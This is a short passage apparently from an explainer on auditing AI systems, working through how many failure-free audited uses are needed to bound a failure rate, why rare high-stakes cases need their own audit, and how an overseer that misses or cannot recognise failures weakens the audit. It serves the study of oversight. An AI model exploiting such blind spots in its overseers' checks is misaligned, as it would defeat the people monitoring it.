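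High-stakes cases need a separate audit. If they make up 1% of use, a random sample of 3,000 uses contains only about 30 of them. Even if none of those 30 fail, the failure rate across all high-stakes cases could still be as high as about 10%. A failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly a million failures in a billion uses.

These numbers also assume that the overseer recognises every failure. If it misses half of them at random, it needs about 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, a larger audit won't reveal it. Checking a forecast of the system's output is easier, because the overseer only has to compare the two.
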